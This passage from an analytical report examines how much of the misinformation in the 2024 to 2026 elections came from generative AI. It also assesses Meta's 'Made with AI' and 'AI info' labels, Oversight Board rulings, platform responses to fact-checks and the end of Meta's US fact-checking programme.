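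The News Literacy Project, an American educational non-profit, collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the 2024 US election. About 6% involved generative AI, and cheapfakes were roughly seven times as common. The 6% figure is close to BOOM's figure of just under 5% for India and EDMO's 4% for Europe, although the three projects chose their material differently. Their agreement makes it less likely that any one result is an accident of selection, but all three could still share a bias, such as a reliance on public posts.

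American campaigns have since used AI more openly. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published fake footage, made with AI, of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, speaking a real quotation that he had given only to a journalist. After the midterm elections of November 2026, TheJournal FactCheck in Ireland debunked a claim, seen by millions, that the congresswoman Ilhan Omar had not given her victory speech in English, according to a round-up from EDMO Ireland. One debunk cannot establish how much of the false material in that campaign came from AI, and the 6% from 2024 cannot be used as an estimate because the European share rose so much in between.

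### Counting worldwide

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined 78 uses of AI that Wired had recorded in that year's elections in many countries, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters so that the government could not identify and punish the people behind the news. An American candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a disclosed voice clone to read out his message.

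For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They conclude that AI gave forgers little they could not already get, and that demand for misinformation matters more than the means of supplying it.

The argument works well for a single fake but less well for a large operation. At a few hundred dollars each, a thousand videos would require a substantial budget, whereas AI brings the cost of each one close to zero. The money-making pages behind much of the later European growth depend on this kind of volume.

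The International Panel on the Information Environment (2025), in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide*, surveyed 50 countries that held competitive national elections and recorded 215 incidents of AI use. It found AI in about four fifths of the elections and judged its role harmful in 69% of the incidents. These findings are compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's result, though they sound more alarming. AI use was widespread across countries, but the panel recorded an average of about four incidents in each. Neither study compares AI with other kinds of falsehood, so neither shows what share of false election content was made with AI.

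Meta reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. The figure covers the campaigns in the United States, India, Indonesia, the European Union and several other places.

The 1% figure is so low partly because of how Meta calculated it. Meta counted only AI content on those topics, but divided it by fact-checked misinformation on every topic, including health hoaxes and scams. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues point out that Meta's programme also leaves out politicians' speeches. Meta gave no underlying numbers, and it had an interest in showing that its platforms had coped. The figure is believable for the content that passed through the programme, but it is a poor estimate of AI's share of election falsehoods.

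### What the counts miss

All of these figures depend on somebody noticing a fake and reporting it. The most obvious gap is private messages: researchers cannot search WhatsApp chats, and the New Hampshire calls became known because recipients complained. Old footage and false captions also travel through private chats, so the gap lowers the measured share of AI fakes only if they are more likely than other falsehoods to stay private. That may be true of audio, but nobody has shown it.

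A better objection is that annual totals count a fake as one item regardless of when it appears or how many voters it reaches. In its brief of 6 June 2024, the day European voting began, EDMO warned that a harmful fake recording could still appear in the final hours, as one had in Slovakia. On Taiwan's election day that January, a group that Microsoft's analysts link to the Chinese state posted fake audio on YouTube of Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, endorsing a candidate. Gou had dropped out of the race two months earlier. YouTube removed the audio before many people heard it.

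Fact-checkers' figures almost entirely omit sexual fakes of women in politics. *Deepfake Pornography Goes to Washington* (American Sunlight Project, 2024) found more than 35,000 mentions of such material on deepfake websites, depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. Fact-checkers rarely have a reason to write about these images, because the images do harm even if nobody believes they are real, and an article could bring them more viewers. A low count of deceptive fakes is therefore not evidence that AI did little damage to candidates.

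A count of fakes also leaves out cases in which people cast doubt on real events or footage. In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd at a rally in Detroit. Thousands of people attended the rally, and many independent cameras filmed them. The accusation resembles the one that BJP politicians made about Yadav's interview, which was also real.

There is some evidence that such denials can work. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals. When the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, support recovered somewhat if the evidence was a written report, but generally not if it was video. They gathered their data before convincing AI video became cheap, so viewers may now be more willing to accept the same excuse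 for a recording.

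## Meta's "Made with AI" label and what platforms did with fact-checks

Meta rewrote its policy on AI fakes in 2024 because of a video that had been edited without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip in which President Biden appeared to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The original footage, from October 2022, showed him placing an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, as she had asked. Someone had looped the moment of contact, and the caption called him a paedophile. Another user who wanted the post removed appealed to the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions.

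In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), published on 5 February, the Oversight Board let the post stay up because Meta's rule banned only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. The clip involved no AI and showed an action rather than speech. The board called the rule incoherent and wanted it to cover audio, actions as well as words, and every method of alteration, since ordinary editing was more common than AI and could mislead just as badly. It also asked Meta to label manipulated media instead of removing it, unless the media broke another rule, because removals can fuel accusations of a cover-up. A minority would have removed the clip as false evidence of a serious crime.

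In April Meta promised to adopt all three of the Oversight Board's recommendations, and the board welcomed the promise in *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. The "Made with AI" label appeared in May. Its wording was narrower than the board had requested, and the Biden clip would not have qualified for it. Meta kept a separate, more prominent label for media altered by any method, but only where the risk of deceiving the public was particularly high.

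### How a post gets the label

Meta applies the ordinary AI label when its software finds a provenance marker or when the person uploading the file discloses the use of AI. A provenance marker is information stored in a file about the tool that made or edited it. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), publishes a standard for these markers. Unlike a detection tool, software that reads markers doesn't look for signs of fakery in the picture itself.

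In May 2024, Meta would have labelled a genuine picture of a rally "Made with AI" if the photographer had used an AI retouching tool to remove a speck of dust and the editing software had written a marker into the file. A forger can avoid the label by using a generator that writes no markers, or by taking a screenshot of the fake, which creates a new file without the marker.

Audio and video were even easier to get past the system, because Meta could read markers only in still images. In October 2024, less than two weeks before an election in Iraqi Kurdistan, a news outlet tied to one of the two main parties posted a recording of the other party's leaders apparently planning to rig the vote. According to the Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, two users reported the post, which had about 200,000 views, but no human reviewed their reports. Meta found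 other copies itself and consulted a news organisation and a partner organisation, which pointed to stilted conversation, disjointed background sound and detection tools' ratings. Meta then labelled some copies but not the one the users had reported.

Meta said it had held back to avoid labelling posts that debunked the recording. The board found this unconvincing because people who saw an unlabelled copy might think it was genuine. In its response to the ruling, *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), Meta said it had changed its guidance and would extend such labels to identical copies, except those shared to condemn or debunk the fake. The exception is sensible, but the change came long after the election.

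### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Photographers soon complained that "Made with AI" was appearing on real pictures with minor edits, PhoneArena reported. Meta acknowledged that the labels had surprised many creators in *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, its account for the Partnership on AI. In July it changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that was only edited with AI, but kept it visible on content generated entirely by AI.

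The changes were fair to photographers, but they also meant that from September, less than two months before the US election, serious alterations could carry the same less visible label as minor ones. A marker that records only the use of an AI editing tool does not distinguish between removing a speck of dust and adding a weapon to someone's hand.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that users saw the "AI info" label more than 380 billion times on Facebook and more than a trillion times on Instagram from 1 to 29 October 2024. They clicked or otherwise acted on it about 26 million times on Facebook and 60 million times on Instagram, or roughly six or seven times per 100,000 views. People can understand a label without clicking on it, so the low rate does not prove that the label failed. The figures do not measure whether anyone believed a post less after seeing the label. Meta had earlier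 given the Oversight Board evidence that labels lose their effect over time, possibly because people see too many of them.

### "Made with AI" and "false" are different judgements

The American candidate with laryngitis used a disclosed AI voice clone, so an AI label on his message would have been accurate, but the message was not false and misled no one. The photograph of a man carrying a dead goose in Columbus did mislead people, because it was used to support a false story about Springfield. It would have had no AI label because it was genuine. False context was far more common than AI in the 2024 counts, so even a perfect AI label would have left most of the misleading material unlabeled.

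Labeling by origin still has advantages. The Oversight Board argued that judging how someone made a recording carries less risk of political bias than judging whether its message is true. A label can also warn people about a fake before a fact-checker has time to investigate.

Fact-checkers have asked for more labels of this kind. In a comment on an AI-made video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, EFCSN (2026) told the Oversight Board that Meta should label AI content whenever there was a reasonable risk of it materially deceiving a significant part of the public, even if the creator meant it as satire. *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* records that the board never ruled on the case because the user deleted the post. EFCSN's Hungarian member, Lakmusz, had generally declined to fact-check videos that were obviously AI-made during that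 campaign. The network therefore wanted a lower threshold for labelling than for fact-checking. It argued that automated labels would cost almost nothing per post and would free fact-checkers for harder cases, but acknowledged that it knew of no technology that could apply them reliably.

### What a fact-checker's rating did

Fact-checkers in Meta's third-party programme investigate posts and give them ratings such as "false", "altered", "partly false" or "missing context". "Altered" covers misleading edits made by any method, so it applies to cheapfakes as well as deepfakes. When the Oversight Board examined the programme in early 2024, Meta put a warning screen over posts rated "false" or "altered", linked to the fact-checker's article and ranked the posts lower in users' feeds. AI labels, including the high-risk ones, do not reduce a post's reach.

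The programme exempts politicians' own statements, so fact-checkers could rate an ordinary user's post claiming that Haitians were eating pets in Springfield, but not the same claim if Trump repeated it on his own page.

Ratings also fail to cover some copies of a video. If a fact-checker rates only the video, Meta labels near-identical videos whatever their captions, but if the fact-checker rates the whole post, Meta labels only posts that match in both video and caption. Fact-checkers had rated other posts containing the looped Biden clip as whole posts, so their ratings did not extend to the copy that the board examined. That copy had only about 30 views, and Meta prioritizes posts that are spreading widely.

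The same gap can affect popular fakes. In June 2025, a Facebook page posted an AI-made video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa, which received more than 700,000 views. AFP had already debunked a very similar video from TikTok. Six users reported the Facebook video, but it received neither a rating nor an AI label, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*.

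### Maldita.es's test of five platforms

The Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es examined how platforms responded to 1,321 election-period posts that fact-checkers had rated false, partially false or AI-generated. The posts came from Elections24Check and covered 26 European countries from 1 February to 6 June 2024. Staff opened each post and recorded any visible response from the platform.

| Platform | Posts with a visible response | Most common response |
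|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 89% | Label linking to a fact-check (77% of posts) |
| Instagram | 71% | Label linking to a fact-check (56%) |
| TikTok | 40% | Removal (32%) |
| X | 29% | Note written by users (14%) |
| YouTube | 24% | General information panel or source label (20%) |

Maldita.es' *Platform Response to Disinformation during the EU Election 2024* (2024) reports in its summary that 45% of posts received no visible response, but its detailed results give 43%. Of the 20 most viewed posts without a response, 18 were on X, each with more than 1.5 million views.

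Meta's platforms did best, though the test probably overstates their performance. Maldita.es counted a post as removed even if the user had deleted it. Many of the fact-checkers who supplied the posts also worked for Meta, so they may have supplied Facebook posts they had already rated. If so, Facebook's score partly measures how well Meta displayed its partners' verdicts. Judging by the percentages, only 41 of the posts came from Instagram, so a single post shifts its result by more than two points. On the other hand, platforms may have quietly reduced the reach of some posts, which Maldita.es could not see.

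Despite these reservations, the difference between Facebook and X is too large to dismiss. Facebook had a routine way to attach a professional fact-check to a post, while X relied mainly on volunteers. The test covered falsehoods of every kind, so it does not show how well either company handled AI fakes in particular.

### The end of the American programme

In January 2025, a month after publishing its figure of less than 1% for AI content, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Fact-checkers replied that they had only added information, and that Meta decided what to remove or demote. The 1% figure came from fact-checkers' ratings, so the decision also left Meta without the data to produce a comparable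 figure for later American elections.

The American partners lost their income from the programme. Organisations elsewhere kept their contracts but had reason to worry, because many were already short of money. Shakti, Elections24Check and the Indian tipline had relied on technology companies too. So fact-checkers have a financial interest in defending the programme, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond what they say.

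Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, which users write and other users rate for helpfulness. Alexios Mantzarlis, the IFCN's first director, found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts debunked by AFP's US bureau since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta responds in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as under the old programme, and that its notes need time to become established. Both sets of figures can be right if volunteers write about different posts from those professionals choose. The IFCN's current director, Angie Holan, fears that "the claims that matter most, especially the polarizing ones, go unnoted".

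The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 published notes from the preceding month and used an AI model to sort them by topic. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians' posts, which the old programme had not allowed, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context.

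Meta still runs the professional fact-checking programme in other countries. In August 2026, under pressure from the EU, it agreed to fact-check misinformation about Spain's border at Ceuta (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*). In September it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, aiming to eventually replace fact-checkers there. It kept the existing programme during the test and did not show the notes to the public (Loupia, 2026, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*). A regional network of 47 fact-checking organisations objected. The Oversight Board also objected, pointing out that the notes themselves often rely on fact-checkers' work (The Straits Times, 2026, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*).

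### The labelling rules in late 2026

The Oversight Board has grown more critical of the AI labels since it first asked for them. In its March 2026 Haifa ruling, it said Meta relied too heavily on uploaders to disclose the use of AI in videos. It also cited reports that Meta applied provenance markers inconsistently to the output of its own AI tools. This is harder to excuse than failing to recognise other companies' output, because Meta controls both the generator and the platform.

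In September 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on a fake video in which a Scottish councillor seemed to excuse rape by refugees. She had reported it, but no human at Meta reviewed it until the board took up the case, and Meta then decided it needed no AI label. The ruling, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, required Meta to remove the video as hate speech. Most board members thought it would otherwise have deserved a "High Risk AI" label, and called for wider use of such labels, steps to limit the spread of deceptive AI content, and heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counted nine recommendations from this case and a related one about a Muslim campaigner. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its recommendations.

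The EU's AI Act also requires AI-generated content to be marked, as Kroet (2025) noted in an article on the Kurdish ruling. Companies that make AI generators must put machine-readable markers in their output, and people or organisations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose it, with lighter requirements for evident satire and art. Legislators originally set these rules to start in August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed giving the makers of existing generators more time to add markers.

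More markers would help Meta detect more AI-generated content, provided that it reads them in audio and video as well as in images. The disclosure duty does not cover someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional reasons, and an anonymous forger is unlikely to obey it.
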